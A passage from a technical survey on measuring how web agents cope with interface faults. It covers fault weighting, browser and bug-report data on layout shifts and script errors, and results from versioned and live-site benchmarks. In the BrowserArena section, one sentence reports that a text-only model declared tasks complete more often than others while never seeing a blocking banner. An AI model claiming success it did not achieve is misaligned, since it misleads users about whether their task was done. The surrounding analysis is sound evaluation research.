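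BreakingWeb's average drop of 22.9 points also depends on its mix of tasks. The published percentages imply that 168 of the 519 tasks mainly test whether the agent can tell the right item from decoys or misleading content, and only 25 mainly test whether it can wait or retry sensibly. The six main agents lost an average of 26 points on the first kind of task and 10 on the second. Slow responses may well be more common than decoys on real sites, in which case a task mix that matched those sites would give a smaller average drop.

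Across the seven kinds of recovery that BreakingWeb tests, the average drop ranges from 7 points for finding another route to 33 for backing out of a blocked one. Different mixes of these tasks could produce any overall drop between those two figures. BreakingWeb reports that its results are stable when the catalogue is reweighted or only part of it is tested. Given that range, the results can be stable only under fairly modest changes in the weights. Reweighting also can't account for faults missing from the catalogue.

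The way designers divide faults into types can affect how much each kind of fault counts. RealGUINoise has separate types for font style, font size, font colour, line height, letter spacing and text shadow, but only one for slow loading. If its tasks were spread evenly over the types, lettering would count six times as much as slow loading. Merging the six lettering types into one would change the average even if the agents and websites stayed the same.

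Fault weights matter again when developers train a model to fix its weaknesses, even if the benchmark is purely diagnostic. A developer with limited time has to choose which weakness to work on first, and fixing a large performance drop on a rare fault may help less than fixing a small drop on a common one. The weights also matter in the training data, because a model that practises mostly on brief network errors could learn to refresh whenever something goes wrong. That might be harmful on a payment page if refreshing submits the order again.

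Designers can avoid much of the problem by publishing a separate result for each fault type, with the number of runs and the severity. Bai and colleagues' table of scores by condition comes close to this. Users who know how often each fault occurs on the sites that matter to them can then treat the fault types as strata and apply their own weights.

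## Field measurements: how web interfaces fail and change

The weights for a benchmark's results would ideally come from a record of every fault that occurred during a random sample of the tasks people give web agents. Nobody seems to have published such a record. But browser makers, testing companies and researchers have measured web faults for other purposes, and a tester can try to assemble a fault profile from their figures.

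The surveys count different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Suppose one survey finds that 20% of sites have unstable layouts and another finds that 1% of form submissions fail. If an unstable site shifts in one page load out of ten, and an agent loads five pages and submits two forms per task, the agent encounters an average of 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.1 layout shifts and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 failed submissions per task. Layout faults are then five times as common as failed submissions, although the ratio of the two survey percentages is 20 to 1.

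### How browsers score a moving page

The standard measure of unexpected movement on a page is Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS). Google's *Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS)* explains why it matters with a page that moves just as a shopper tries to cancel a large order, so that the shopper confirms it instead. The browser compares each frame it draws with the previous one. Whenever a visible element starts in a new position, the browser calculates

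layout shift score = impact fraction × distance fraction.

The impact fraction is the share of the screen that the moving elements occupy in either frame. The distance fraction is the greatest distance any of them moved, divided by the screen's width or height, whichever is larger. The browser adds up the scores of shifts that follow each other within a second, in bursts of up to five seconds. The page's CLS is the highest total from any burst. Google rates a CLS of 0.1 or less as good and anything above 0.25 as poor.

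Suppose a restaurant's booking form fills the width of a phone's screen and 320 of its 800 pixels of height. An advertisement loads above the form and pushes it down by 80 pixels. The form's old and new positions together cover 400 pixels of height, so the impact fraction is 400/800 = 0.5. The distance fraction is 80/800 = 0.1, and the score is the product of the two, 0.05. Half a second later a photograph loads and pushes the form down by another 80 pixels, which brings the CLS to 0.10.

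That page still counts as good, but its Confirm button has moved 160 pixels, so an agent that clicks the button's position from an earlier screenshot will miss. A small button can move further without affecting the score much. If a button that covers 2% of the screen jumps halfway down the page by itself, the impact fraction is 0.04, the distance fraction is 0.5 and the score is only 0.02. CLS gives more weight to large elements because it measures how much a shift disturbs a reader, but an agent's click depends on the position of one particular control.

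### How many sites have unstable layouts

Google collects CLS measurements from people's browsers and publishes them in the Chrome User Experience Report (CrUX). For June 2026, Google reported good CLS on 81.4% of 18.2 million sites. The HTTP Archive, a community project that tracks how people build websites, breaks down the July 2025 CrUX data by device in *Performance*.

| Device | Good | Needs improvement | Poor |
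|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 72% | 17% | 9–10% |
| Mobile | 81% | 10% | 9–10% |

These figures are shares of sites. Google judges a site by its 75th percentile score, so up to a quarter of a good site's page loads can be unstable, meaning they score above 0.1. The average share of unstable loads per site could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. It is about 5% if the good sites have no unstable loads and the other 18.6% of sites are unstable in just over a quarter of loads (0.186 × 25%). It is 39% if every good site is unstable in a quarter of its loads and every other site is unstable in all of them.

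A tester can narrow that range, because CrUX includes a histogram of scores for each site. The tester could pick the booking sites an agent is likely to use and read off the share of page loads above 0.1.

According to Google's *CrUX methodology*, the histograms come from Chrome users on desktop computers and Android who share usage statistics and sync their browsing history. CrUX leaves out iPhones, other browsers such as Microsoft Edge, and sites with too few visitors. It probably also misses most web agents, since an automated browser that starts with a blank profile has no synced history.

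Google also publishes data for single pages, but only for those that search engines can index. Checkout pages often can't be indexed, so testers can't look up their data separately, although their page loads count toward the site's average. Among the pages that HTTP Archive could compare, home pages differed little from other pages. On desktop, 71% of home pages and 73% of other pages had good CLS.

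The HTTP Archive also tests more than 16 million websites a month (*Web Almanac*, 2025). These tests help explain why content moves on pages. On 65% of desktop pages, at least one image has no stated dimensions, so the browser reserves no space for it and pushes other content aside when it loads. The median page has two such images, and a tenth of desktop pages have 26 or more. The median height of these images is about 100 pixels, and on desktop pages a tenth are taller than about 413 pixels.

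A benchmark designer could use these figures to make layout faults more realistic. The designer could delay an image above a button and draw the image's height from the measured distribution, instead of moving the button by an arbitrary distance. The number of images would need adjusting, because an image that loads late at the bottom of a page doesn't move anything the agent is using.

### Layout changes that CLS leaves out

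CLS compares consecutive frames within a single visit, so it captures movement during loading but misses redesigns between visits and distortions present from the start. It also excludes some movement within a visit.

| Change on the booking page | Does CLS count it? |
|---|---|
| A late advertisement pushes the Confirm button down | Yes |
| The form expands within half a second of a click | No, since the visitor probably expected it |
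| The button slides across the page through a style rule called a transform | No |
| A pop-up covers the button without moving it | No |
| The button was on the left last month and is on the right today | No |
| The button is tilted from the first frame onward | No |

The last row describes the kind of visual distortion that StressWeb injects. Bai and colleagues cite a book chapter on CLS among their evidence that real interfaces vary. But a page with permanently tilted buttons would have a CLS of zero, so CLS data can't show how common such pages are. No other large survey seems to measure static distortion either.

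The half-second rule in CLS suits people better than agents. A person who opens a menu sees the rest of the page move and adjusts, but an agent that plans two clicks from one screenshot may misplace the second. CLS will not count the shift that caused the mistake.

Even for movement during loading, CLS doesn't record whether anyone was about to click. An agent may take several seconds to choose an action after receiving a screenshot. A shift during those seconds can cause a wrong click, while the same shift before the screenshot is harmless. Browsers let scripts log each layout shift as it happens, so a tester could run an agent on live sites and count the shifts that move its target between screenshot and click. That would give the per-action rate needed for a fault profile.

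### Script errors on live sites

Most buttons on modern pages rely on JavaScript. When one piece of JavaScript fails, the browser usually keeps running the rest, so the page can look normal while a button does nothing. The browser logs the error in a console that visitors don't normally see.

*JavaScript Errors in the Wild*, by Ocariza, Pattabiraman and Zorn, counted JavaScript error messages on 50 of the 100 most visited websites in 2011. The researchers recorded 15 short, ordinary interactions on each site and replayed them nine times. They found errors on every site except Google's search page, with an average of about four distinct messages per site.

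About 52% of the distinct error messages reported a denied permission, typically because an advertisement tried to read something that belonged to the surrounding page. Such an error probably wouldn't stop a booking. Another 28% involved undefined names, such as a call to a function that didn't exist, and 9% involved missing values. Ocariza and colleagues did not examine how the errors affected visitors, so their counts can't be used as rates of broken buttons.

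They classed 72% of the errors as non-deterministic, meaning that the number of occurrences varied between identical runs. One error on CNN's site, for example, appeared 25, 20 and 16 times in three runs. Because the 72% includes errors like this one that occurred in every run, fewer than 72% of the errors were sometimes absent altogether.

The speed of interaction also affected which errors occurred. Ocariza and colleagues replayed the tests with no pause, a half-second pause and a one-second pause between actions. On CNN's site, one call to a missing advertising function failed only without a pause, and another error appeared only with the one-second pause. Some errors arose because the test left a page while its code was still running. Ocariza and colleagues warn that leaving this early could interrupt saving a document. A web agent may wait ten seconds and then perform several actions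 at once, so errors recorded at human speed may not match the ones it triggers.

These figures are dated, since the tests ran in Firefox 3.6 on sites that have changed many times since. *We rendered a million web pages to learn how the web breaks* reports a larger crawl from 2020, in which CatchJS, a company that sells error tracking, loaded the front pages of the million most popular domains. It found type errors, which occur when code receives the wrong kind of value, on 4.7% of sites, and traced 97% of these errors to missing values.

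The difference between 4.7% and 49 sites out of 50 is partly because CatchJS's figure covers only one kind of error. The crawl also loaded each front page without interacting with it, so it would miss a Confirm button that fails when pressed.

A Confirm button can fail if a visitor clicks it before the code that handles the click has loaded. This is an example of an event race, in which a page's behaviour depends on which of two events happens first. Adamsen, Møller and Tip (2017), in *Practical Initialization Race Detection for JavaScript Web Applications*, examined 218 reports of races by hand. Of these, 111 led to uncaught errors in the page's code, and at least 47 affected how the website worked. A tester can use this as evidence that early clicks sometimes do nothing on real sites. But these figures count reports from a detection program, and converting them into a rate per page load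 would require knowing how often visitors click that early.

### Bugs that developers fixed

Bug reports contain more information than console messages because they usually describe what the site should have done. *A Study of Causes and Consequences of Client-Side JavaScript Bugs* (Ocariza, Bajaj and colleagues, 2016) classified 502 reports from four programming libraries and 15 web applications, including WordPress, the course platform Moodle and the webmail program Roundcube.

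About 68% of the faults involved the DOM, the tree of elements that makes up a page. In a typical case, the code looks for an element under a name that doesn't exist. If that element is the Confirm button, the code may never attach the booking function to it. DOM faults also made up about 80% of the highest-impact category, which covers crashes, lost data and security problems.

Of the 341 faults that involved the DOM, 195 (57%) produced a wrong result without any error message, compared with 14% of the other faults. Error messages would not help most agents anyway, because they go to the console and not to the page. An agent that works from screenshots would see a button that did nothing, with or without a message.

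Ocariza and colleagues took at most 30 reports from each project. Their search returned 1,209 reports for Moodle and 49 for the software behind Wikipedia, but each contributed 30. Weighting the 15 applications by the size of their search results would change the share of DOM faults only from 68% to 66%, because the share is similar in most of the applications.

Weighting each bug by how many visitors it affected could matter much more, but the study's figures, like patch counts, don't include that information. The study also leaves out commercial sites, since few companies publish their bug reports, and it covers only bugs that had already been fixed. The results are therefore useful for choosing which interaction faults to inject, but not for estimating how often an agent will encounter one.

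### Changed controls and workflows

The best evidence of how working sites change their controls comes from the recorded scripts programmers use to test websites, because these changes produce no error messages or bug reports. The scripts repeat a fixed series of clicks and entries, and some stop working after a new release.

*SkillShift-Bench*, a benchmark of how well agents can reuse learned procedures, draws on two studies of why web automation scripts break, by Hammoudi and colleagues (2016) and Imtiaz and colleagues (2019). As *SkillShift-Bench* summarises them, scripts break mostly because locators and page structure change, and less often because a function has disappeared. A locator is the rule a script uses to find an element, such as "the button named confirm-1".

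This research counts broken scripts, which don't always correspond to agent failures. If a programmer renames a button from confirm-1 to confirm-2 in the code, the script fails, but an agent that reads the screen is unaffected. If a new release adds a misleading second button, the script may still find the right one while the agent clicks the wrong one. A tester would have to go through the breakages and keep only the changes that could confuse an agent.

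Exposure to redesigns also depends on the agent's memory. Suppose a restaurant changes its booking form twice a year. An agent that uses the form every week from a stored procedure finds it changed on 2 visits out of 52. An agent that starts from scratch on each visit has no stored procedure for the redesign to break. If the new form is harder for that agent than the old one, the difficulty lasts for every visit until the next redesign.

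There seem to be no field measurements of changed click rules, the fault type that caused the largest drops in StressWeb. None of the studies above records how often a live site starts to require a double click where a single click used to work, or how many sites have such controls. Console errors wouldn't reveal these changes, because the page works as its programmers intended. Bai and colleagues point out that interaction rules on real sites are often implicit or depart from common conventions, which supports including this fault type in a benchmark but doesn't show how much weight it should have.

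### Failed requests and slow responses

Execution faults have the longest history of measurement. For the network errors in WAREX, Kara and colleagues cite Padmanabhan and colleagues (2006) as evidence that connection problems such as timeouts are common. For temporary server errors, they cite Singh (2005) and Ma and Tian (2007) and note that retrying the request usually deals with such errors.

The rates in these studies would be a poor choice for a present-day fault profile. In 2006 the first iPhone was not yet on sale, and the networks and servers of the time are now largely out of use.

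CrUX is the largest public record of what people experience on the web, but it can't provide current rates for the execution faults that WAREX injects. Google leaves out page loads that return any status code other than 200, the code for success. If a booking site shows a server error to every visitor for an hour, the data includes none of those page loads and the site's scores stay the same.

CrUX does cover slow pages, including by measuring the time until the largest visible element appears. In July 2025, according to HTTP Archive, 74% of desktop sites and 62% of mobile sites met the recommended limit of 2.5 seconds, while 7% of desktop sites and 13% of mobile sites were rated poor, meaning slower than 4 seconds. The poor category would include both WAREX's 10-second delay and a 5-second delay, although most agents would react to them differently. A tester who wanted the frequency of 10-second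 delays would need finer data.

A second measure is the time between a click or keystroke and the next change the browser draws. It should be no more than 200 milliseconds, a target that 97% of desktop sites and 77% of mobile sites met. On mobile devices, 80% of home pages met it, compared with 69% of pages further inside the site. HTTP Archive suggests that inner pages have more complicated features, such as filters and forms that check what a visitor types. Agents do much of their work on such pages, so home-page data would overstate how responsive sites are for agents.

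Measures of loading speed and responsiveness don't detect dropped submissions. A restaurant's page can score well on loading, responsiveness and layout stability even if the site fails to store the reservation.

Programmers who test websites also struggle with slow responses. A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next although the code is the same, often because the test clicks before the page is ready. Bai and colleagues cite work by Pei and colleagues on how long tests should wait for delayed responses (2025) and on visual flakiness (2026). Such research is useful for setting realistic delays, but the share of flaky tests in a project would be a misleading fault rate. Programmers add waiting times where they expect trouble, so a very slow site can have few flaky tests.

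A site's owner could measure dropped submissions directly by comparing the requests that browsers send with the reservations in the database. If the fault is rare, this requires many submissions. Estimating a failure rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000. A restaurant with 50 online bookings a day would collect that many in just over a year, and a large booking company would need much less time. But companies have little reason to publish the result.

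### Pop-ups and consent banners

Pop-ups are common, but the measurements described so far don't count them. CLS doesn't register a window that covers the page without moving anything. In its release notes for March 2024, Google attributed faster responses on a large number of sites to changes by companies that supply consent banners. Consent banners, at least, must therefore be widespread, though the notes don't give the share of pages that have one.

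A count of sites with consent banners would only partly measure how often an agent encounters them, because that also depends on whether its browser keeps data from earlier visits. Someone who uses the same restaurant site every month typically answers the banner once, since the choice is saved, but an agent that starts each task with a blank profile has to answer it every time.

The kind of pop-up matters too. Kara and colleagues found that agents typically coped with harmless pop-ups that had a close button, but StressWeb's more varied pop-ups clearly lowered scores. A fault profile would need separate frequencies for simple and awkward pop-ups, because a single figure for all of them could give the awkward kind far too much weight.

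### Faults that nobody reports

Bug reports over-represent persistent faults that developers can reproduce. Suppose a site takes 500 bookings a day. One fault breaks the Confirm button completely for two days and stops 1,000 bookings. Another drops one submission in 200 for a year, about 910 in total. Someone will probably report the first fault within the hour, but the second may never be reported, because each customer who tries again succeeds and forgets about it.

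Ocariza and colleagues selected fixed bugs for a good reason, to avoid spurious reports, but this makes the bias stronger. Faults that developers can't reproduce are hard to fix, and the 2011 study suggests that many script errors vary from run to run.

Uneven reporting can greatly distort a fault profile. Suppose a site has 70 intermittent faults and 30 lasting ones, and its developers report and fix 10% of the intermittent faults and 80% of the lasting ones. Their records will contain 7 intermittent faults and 24 lasting ones, so intermittent faults will make up 23% of the records, although they are 70% of the real faults. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would recover the true numbers, but the reporting rates are usually unknown. A company could estimate them by injecting a few faults into its own site and seeing how many its staff report.

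Because of this bias, a fault profile built from bug reports would contain too many lasting faults and too few brief ones, so tests based on it would underrate agents that are good at retrying.

### Faults that only software notices

CrUX measures what people experience, so it can miss changes to a page's code. If a new release removes the hidden label that identifies the Confirm button to screen readers, the page's appearance, speed and CLS stay the same, but an agent that works from the accessibility tree may no longer be able to identify the button's purpose.

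Some differences may affect only automated visitors. Bai and colleagues attribute irregular page code partly to sites' defences against crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. If a site scrambles its text only for browsers that look automated, data from ordinary Chrome users won't show the scrambling. Recorded tests might reveal it, but they usually run on a company's internal copy of the site, where such defences may be switched off.

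Measurements of people's experience also include faults that hardly affect agents. A 400-millisecond response annoys a person but makes no difference to an agent that spends five seconds choosing its next action. A layout shift that moves a paragraph while someone is reading it is harmless to an agent that has already read the page's text. A fault profile copied from CrUX would therefore give too much weight to some faults and too little to others, and these errors might not cancel out.

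The practical remedy is to record faults from the agent's side. A tester could save each page as the agent received it, the agent's action, and the site's response, then have people classify the faults in a random sample of these records. The resulting profile would apply only to that kind of agent, so a screenshot agent and a text agent on the same site would need separate profiles.

### How quickly the figures change

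Fault rates change as companies rebuild their sites, though layout stability has changed slowly. According to Google, the share of sites without good Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS) scores fell from 22.9% to 18.6% between March 2024 and June 2026, a relative fall of about 19%.

In the worked example from the statistical section, displaced controls made up 70% of all faults and overall coverage was 78%. If displaced controls became 19% less common and the other faults stayed the same, the share of displaced controls would fall to about 65%. Coverage would fall to about 76%, even though the agent handles each type of fault as well as before. This change in coverage is smaller than the sampling margin of 4.6 points, so two-year-old weights for this kind of fault would still be usable.

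Some changes happen much faster because thousands of sites depend on the same supplier. In 2024, Google changed the code that places advertisements on many sites. Among sites that used it, the share with good responsiveness on mobile rose from 56% to 66%. In 2025, the website builder Duda, which had about 40,000 sites in CrUX, removed a setting that limited how browsers store pages. Google reported that 1.8% more Duda sites then had good CLS. Faults on different sites are therefore not independent, and a tester who samples many sites from one supplier learns less than they would from the same number of unrelated sites.

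The definition of CLS has also changed. The original score added up every layout shift during a visit. SpeedCurve, a company that monitors website speed, explains that this gave huge scores to applications that stay open on one page, and that Google switched in 2021 to counting only the worst burst of shifts. Scores from 2020 are therefore not comparable with today's. Google's *Evolving Cumulative Layout Shift in web tooling* describes how to obtain both the old and new scores during the switch.

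Smaller data corrections can also look like real improvements. The share of sites with good CLS rose from 78.3% to 79.6% in July 2025, after Google fixed a problem with data from Android devices. That rise equals almost a third of the total gain between March 2024 and June 2026.

Measures of responsiveness from real visits and from laboratory tests can move in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2025, more mobile sites responded quickly to real visitors, but in HTTP Archive's laboratory tests, the median time a mobile page was too busy to respond rose by 58%, to 1.9 seconds. HTTP Archive suggests that people's phones have become faster, which hides the effect of heavier code, while its tests keep simulating the same device. For an agent running in a small virtual machine, page responsiveness may be closer to the laboratory result.

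The mix of fault types may change less than fault rates do. In the 2016 study by Ocariza and colleagues, the share of JavaScript bugs that involved the DOM fell by only about 7 percentage points over ten years. So an old study can still help a tester decide which types of fault to inject, even when its rates are out of date.

### The best source for each class of fault

| Fault class | Best source | Unit | Gap |
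|---|---|---|---|
| Layout: movement during loading | CrUX data from Google | Site, judged by its page loads | No record of whether a control moved just before a click |
| Layout: redesign between visits | Hammoudi and colleagues; Imtiaz and colleagues | Broken test script | Includes changes that agents don't notice; no rate per visit |
| Layout: static distortion | None found | None | Frequency unknown |
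| Interaction: broken controls | Ocariza and colleagues (2016) | Fixed bug report | No count of affected visits; reports end in 2015 |
| Interaction: clicks before the page is ready | Adamsen and colleagues | Report from a race detector | No rate per page load |
| Interaction: changed click rules | None found | None | Frequency unknown |
| Execution: network and server errors | Padmanabhan and colleagues; Ma and Tian | Failed access or request | About 20 years old; CrUX leaves out error responses |
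| Execution: slow responses | HTTP Archive | Site, judged by its page loads | All loading times above 4 seconds in one category |
| Execution: dropped submissions | Site owners' own records | Submission | Rarely public |
| Execution: pop-ups and consent banners | Indirect evidence from Google | None | No rate per task or per kind of pop-up |

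## Tests on real interface versions and live websites

Two benchmarks test how agents perform when developers rearrange a working page by giving them the same tasks on several versions of a website. Bug reports and layout data can't show this. Other researchers run agents on live sites and classify the failures afterwards.

### Three websites in six versions

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces. They used the Web Design Museum, an online collection of old site designs, to find when the look of the web changed markedly. For each site, they rebuilt five interfaces from pages saved by the Internet Archive, one for each era, and made the sixth a plain, minimal page that serves as a control. The encyclopedia's five era-based interfaces run from Wikipedia's 2001 design to its current one.

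The versions differ in behavior as well as appearance. The 2001 version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. In the newest version of the news site, an agent has to click an icon before it can type a search, and the newest version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. Changing the version can therefore introduce layout, interaction and execution disturbances at the same time.

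All six versions of a site use the same articles or products. Each of the 231 goals, such as ordering the cheapest nuts in the shop and reporting the confirmation code, keeps its wording and correct answer. Live websites can't be held constant in this way, because a redesign can take years and the content changes in the meantime. The Internet Archive's copies wouldn't work either, because an agent that runs a new search there requests a page that nobody saved.

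The table gives success rates for two untrained models. Each worked from either the accessibility tree or a screenshot with a number on every clickable element.

| Model and input | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (newest) | 6 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, text | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, numbered screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
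| Gemma-3 12B, text | 19.7% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, numbered screenshot | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents working from images are more vulnerable to redesigns. The result is clear for Qwen, whose scores on its best and worst interface versions differ by 18.8 points. The gaps for text are harder to interpret because each score comes from only 103 test goals with three runs each. With six equally hard versions, chance alone would produce an average gap of up to about 6 points between the best and worst. Text input also suits these tasks, since three quarters of the goals need no visual information.

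The change from version 4 to version 5 is more relevant to present-day agents, because no agent in use will have to handle a return to a 2001 interface. Excluding plain screenshots and one model that solved almost nothing, success fell in all 13 combinations of model and input, by between 0.9 and 8.1 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to attribute all 13 to chance.

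People scored 97.1% on all six versions. The scores are identical partly because participants first tried each goal on one randomly chosen version, then repeated only the goals they had failed, plus some harder ones, on all six.

Ishmam and Marino also report a flip rate, the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one version and fails on at least one other. They treat a flip as a sign that the version caused the failure. An untrained Qwen-3 4B had a flip rate of 75.3%. But its average success rate was 20.4%, and an agent with that chance of success on every goal and each of the six versions would flip on 1 − 0.796⁶ − 0.204⁶ = 75% of goals by luck. Real goals vary in difficulty, so luck would produce a lower rate than this.

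### What training on several versions changed

To create the training examples, people refined a plan for each goal on one version, and GPT-5 followed that plan on all six versions. Smaller models were then trained on GPT-5's successful runs. After training, Qwen-3 4B rose from 20.4% to 37.7%.

Training on one interface version could lower a model's score on another. After training only on the oldest version, Qwen-3 4B scored 23.0% on that version but 9.7% on the newest, down from 18.8% without training. Training on the five historical versions raised its score on the sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. The sixth version is the minimal control, so this result is weaker evidence about future redesigns than a test on a newer design would be.

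The models in these tests are small, and a redesign may barely affect stronger ones. GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks, or 98.6%, across all six versions. It had a plan that people had checked, so its score isn't comparable with the others, but the differences between interfaces can't have lowered it much.

The versions are also reconstructions. No article pages from the 2001 Wikipedia were available, so Ishmam and Marino extrapolated from its home page. They measured features such as the amount of styling code and found that these changed over time much as on the real web, though they don't claim that the versions match particular years. Some of the reported variety comes from the control. The shop's pages average between 4 and 35 clickable or editable elements depending on the version, but between 21 and 35 excluding the control.

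### Real upgrades of GitLab, Magento and WordPress

*SkillShift-Bench* installs actual software instead of reconstructing it. It pairs a 2019 release of GitLab, a site where programmers manage projects, with one from 2023, and version 1.9.3 of Magento, which runs online shops, with version 2.4.6. It also puts two themes on the same WordPress site. Agents learn reusable procedures, called skills, on the older version or first theme and then attempt 355 tasks.

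Four rules, or invariants, keep a task the same across versions:

- **Goal:** the instruction asks for the same thing.
- **Entities:** the same projects, products or posts exist in both versions.
- **Functionality:** every operation the task requires is still available.
- **Outcome:** the success test accepts the equivalent result.

Without the third rule, an agent could fail because Magento had removed a feature. The benchmark's designers also checked by hand that each task could be solved in every condition.

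Each of the two versions appears undisturbed, with a perceptual disturbance, and with an execution disturbance, which makes six conditions. The perceptual disturbance changes fonts, spacing and button styles, shifts some elements slightly, and alters the names and tags in the page's code. The execution disturbance is a window that covers the page and intercepts every click until the agent closes it.

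The tests covered four methods of learning skills. AWM stores procedures as written instructions, ASI stores them as short programs, and WALT stores them as tools built from a site's own functions. SkillWeaver explores a site and writes functions for what it finds. The table shows averages over three language models.

| Method | Old version, undisturbed | New version, undisturbed | Old version, perceptual | Old version, execution |
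|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| AWM | 50.1% | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.5% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 43.5% | 25.5% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 28.8% | 15.6% |
| Average | 46.4% | 35.5% | 41.1% | 22.0% |

Outdated skills probably explain only part of the loss on new versions. ASI lost 11.8 points even though it used no skill on most tasks, averaging 0.18 skill calls per task on the old versions and 0.10 on the new ones. The new interfaces must have been harder for it in other ways.

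### How closely the synthetic disturbances match a real upgrade

This is the closest available to a direct test of whether injected disturbances resemble real changes. On average, the real change lowered success by 10.9 points, the perceptual disturbance by 5.3 and the execution disturbance by 24.4. But the size of a drop is a poor measure of resemblance because, as in StressWeb, it depends on the disturbance's settings. For example, ASI's success on the new Magento fell from 16.7% to 7.9% when the blocking window appeared on every page instead of once per task.

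A better test is whether the methods that lost the most points to the injected disturbances also lost the most to the new versions. On the whole, they didn't. SkillWeaver lost the most points to the new versions (17.3) but the fewest to the blocking window (19.5). AWM lost the most to the perceptual disturbance, but ASI and SkillWeaver both lost more than AWM to the new versions. The undisturbed scores ranked the four methods in the same order as the scores on the new versions, so the disturbed scores would have added nothing to a tester's prediction of which method would do best after an upgrade. This is only weak evidence, because there were just four methods and three of them scored within a point of each other on the new versions.

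Agents also failed in different ways. *SkillShift-Bench* examined Magento tasks that ASI, running on GPT-5 mini, solved before a change but failed after it.

| Change | Tasks newly failed | Average steps, before and after | Runs that used up the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 13 | 5.4 and 6.2 | 6 |
| Perceptual disturbance | 10 | 5.9 and 9.7 | 9 |
| Execution disturbance | 29 | 5.4 and 9.5 | 26 |

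With a synthetic disturbance, the agent usually repeated itself until it ran out of steps, but on the new version it more often stopped early with a wrong answer. For example, when asked for the total of the last five completed orders, it took one action and reported an outdated figure without finding the relocated order page. Fixing the looping would therefore improve results a lot on the synthetic disturbances but perhaps only a little after a real upgrade.

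Real interface changes can also raise an agent's success rate. With one language model, AWM's success on Magento rose from 32.5% on the old version to 49.1% on the new one. Perturbation benchmarks don't include helpful changes like this because their designers choose disturbances to make a site harder. To represent real redesigns, a benchmark would need changes with a range of effects, including some that help the agent.

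The effects of both disturbances did carry over to the new versions. The perceptual disturbance removed 11% of successes on the old versions and 17% on the new ones, and the blocking window removed 53% and 57%. If this holds more widely, testers don't have to remeasure how an agent handles blocking windows after every redesign.

None of these figures gives a rate of harm per release. *SkillShift-Bench* chose pairs with large differences and rejected pairs with only cosmetic differences. An agent that uses GitLab every week would encounter the four years of changes gradually.

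### Agents on live websites

Unlike paired versions, live sites show disturbances at the rate they really occur. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They first checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. If tasks went out of date at a steady rate over about two years, roughly 27% did so each year. This figure includes tasks that expired for reasons unrelated to the interface, so it is at best a loose upper limit on how often redesigns break a stored procedure.

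Six agents attempted the 300 tasks, and people judged the results. The best, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61%. Several agents had reported nearly 90% on WebVoyager, the live-site benchmark to which Kara and colleagues added network and script failures. WebVoyager's tasks are easy. A simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A high score on some live sites therefore doesn't guarantee success on others, and it doesn't show how an agent handles faults.

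Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out) would have stopped every agent. This makes the comparison between agents fairer, but it also removes a disturbance that users of web agents encounter.

In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), participants submitted 109 tasks for the open web, watched two agents attempt each one, and marked the steps that went wrong. Two recurring problems, CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners, came from the sites. A third was agents' choice to go straight to a web address when a search would have been quicker.

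To test the effect of banners, agents attempted 80 tasks on the BBC's site, which reliably showed a privacy notice. DeepSeek-R1, which can't see images, never detected the banner, yet it declared tasks complete more often than any other model. Participants in the main study also ranked it highest. If users often can't tell that a task has failed, their complaints will be an unreliable record of faults.

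### Failures caused by the site and by the agent

*WebFovea* (2026), which describes a screenshot-based agent, gives the clearest count. The paper sorts 100 live tasks by the best result from any run. The numbers are approximate, and some tasks belong in two rows.

| Best result | Tasks | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 55 | None |
| Site unreachable from the researchers' network | 16 | Site or network |
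| Reference answer outdated or differently defined | 13 | Benchmark |
| Image CAPTCHA, page drawn as a single picture, or answer spread over several pages | 6 | Site and agent |
| Agent could not operate a frame, chart or control | 4 | Agent |
| Agent missed the route or decided wrongly | 3 | Agent |

Unreachable sites caused more than twice as many failed tasks as the 7 that were clearly the agent's fault. But a task counts as correct if any run solved it, which hides an agent's occasional mistakes, as RealGUINoise's best-of-three scoring does. The agent's share of the failures would be larger on a single attempt.

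Some of the 16 unreachable sites might have been reachable from another network, and Anupam and colleagues note that changing the network address can reduce the number of CAPTCHAs an agent sees. The rate of blocked visits therefore depends on the test set-up as much as on the websites.

Most published success rates can't be split this way. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that some evaluations count CAPTCHAs and server outages as agent failures, while others don't mention them. Two equally able agents could therefore get quite different scores on the same sites.

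Even a perfect classification of failures wouldn't give a fault profile, because it leaves out the faults the agent handled. Suppose an agent meets 100 consent banners and closes 95, and meets 5 CAPTCHAs and gets past 1. Its failures are 5 banners and 4 CAPTCHAs, so the two look about equally common, although banners are 20 times as frequent. Estimating coverage requires counting all 105 faults, including those in successful runs. A random sample of the agent's own records could supply that count.

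Repeating a live test is difficult as well. If an agent's score falls between March and June, the cause may be the agent, a website redesign or new bot protection, and nobody can restore the March websites to find out. *WebFovea* suggests saving a dated screenshot as evidence for each reference answer. The screenshots would expose outdated answers, but they wouldn't let anyone test a second agent under the same conditions.

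### Predicting live success from a benchmark score

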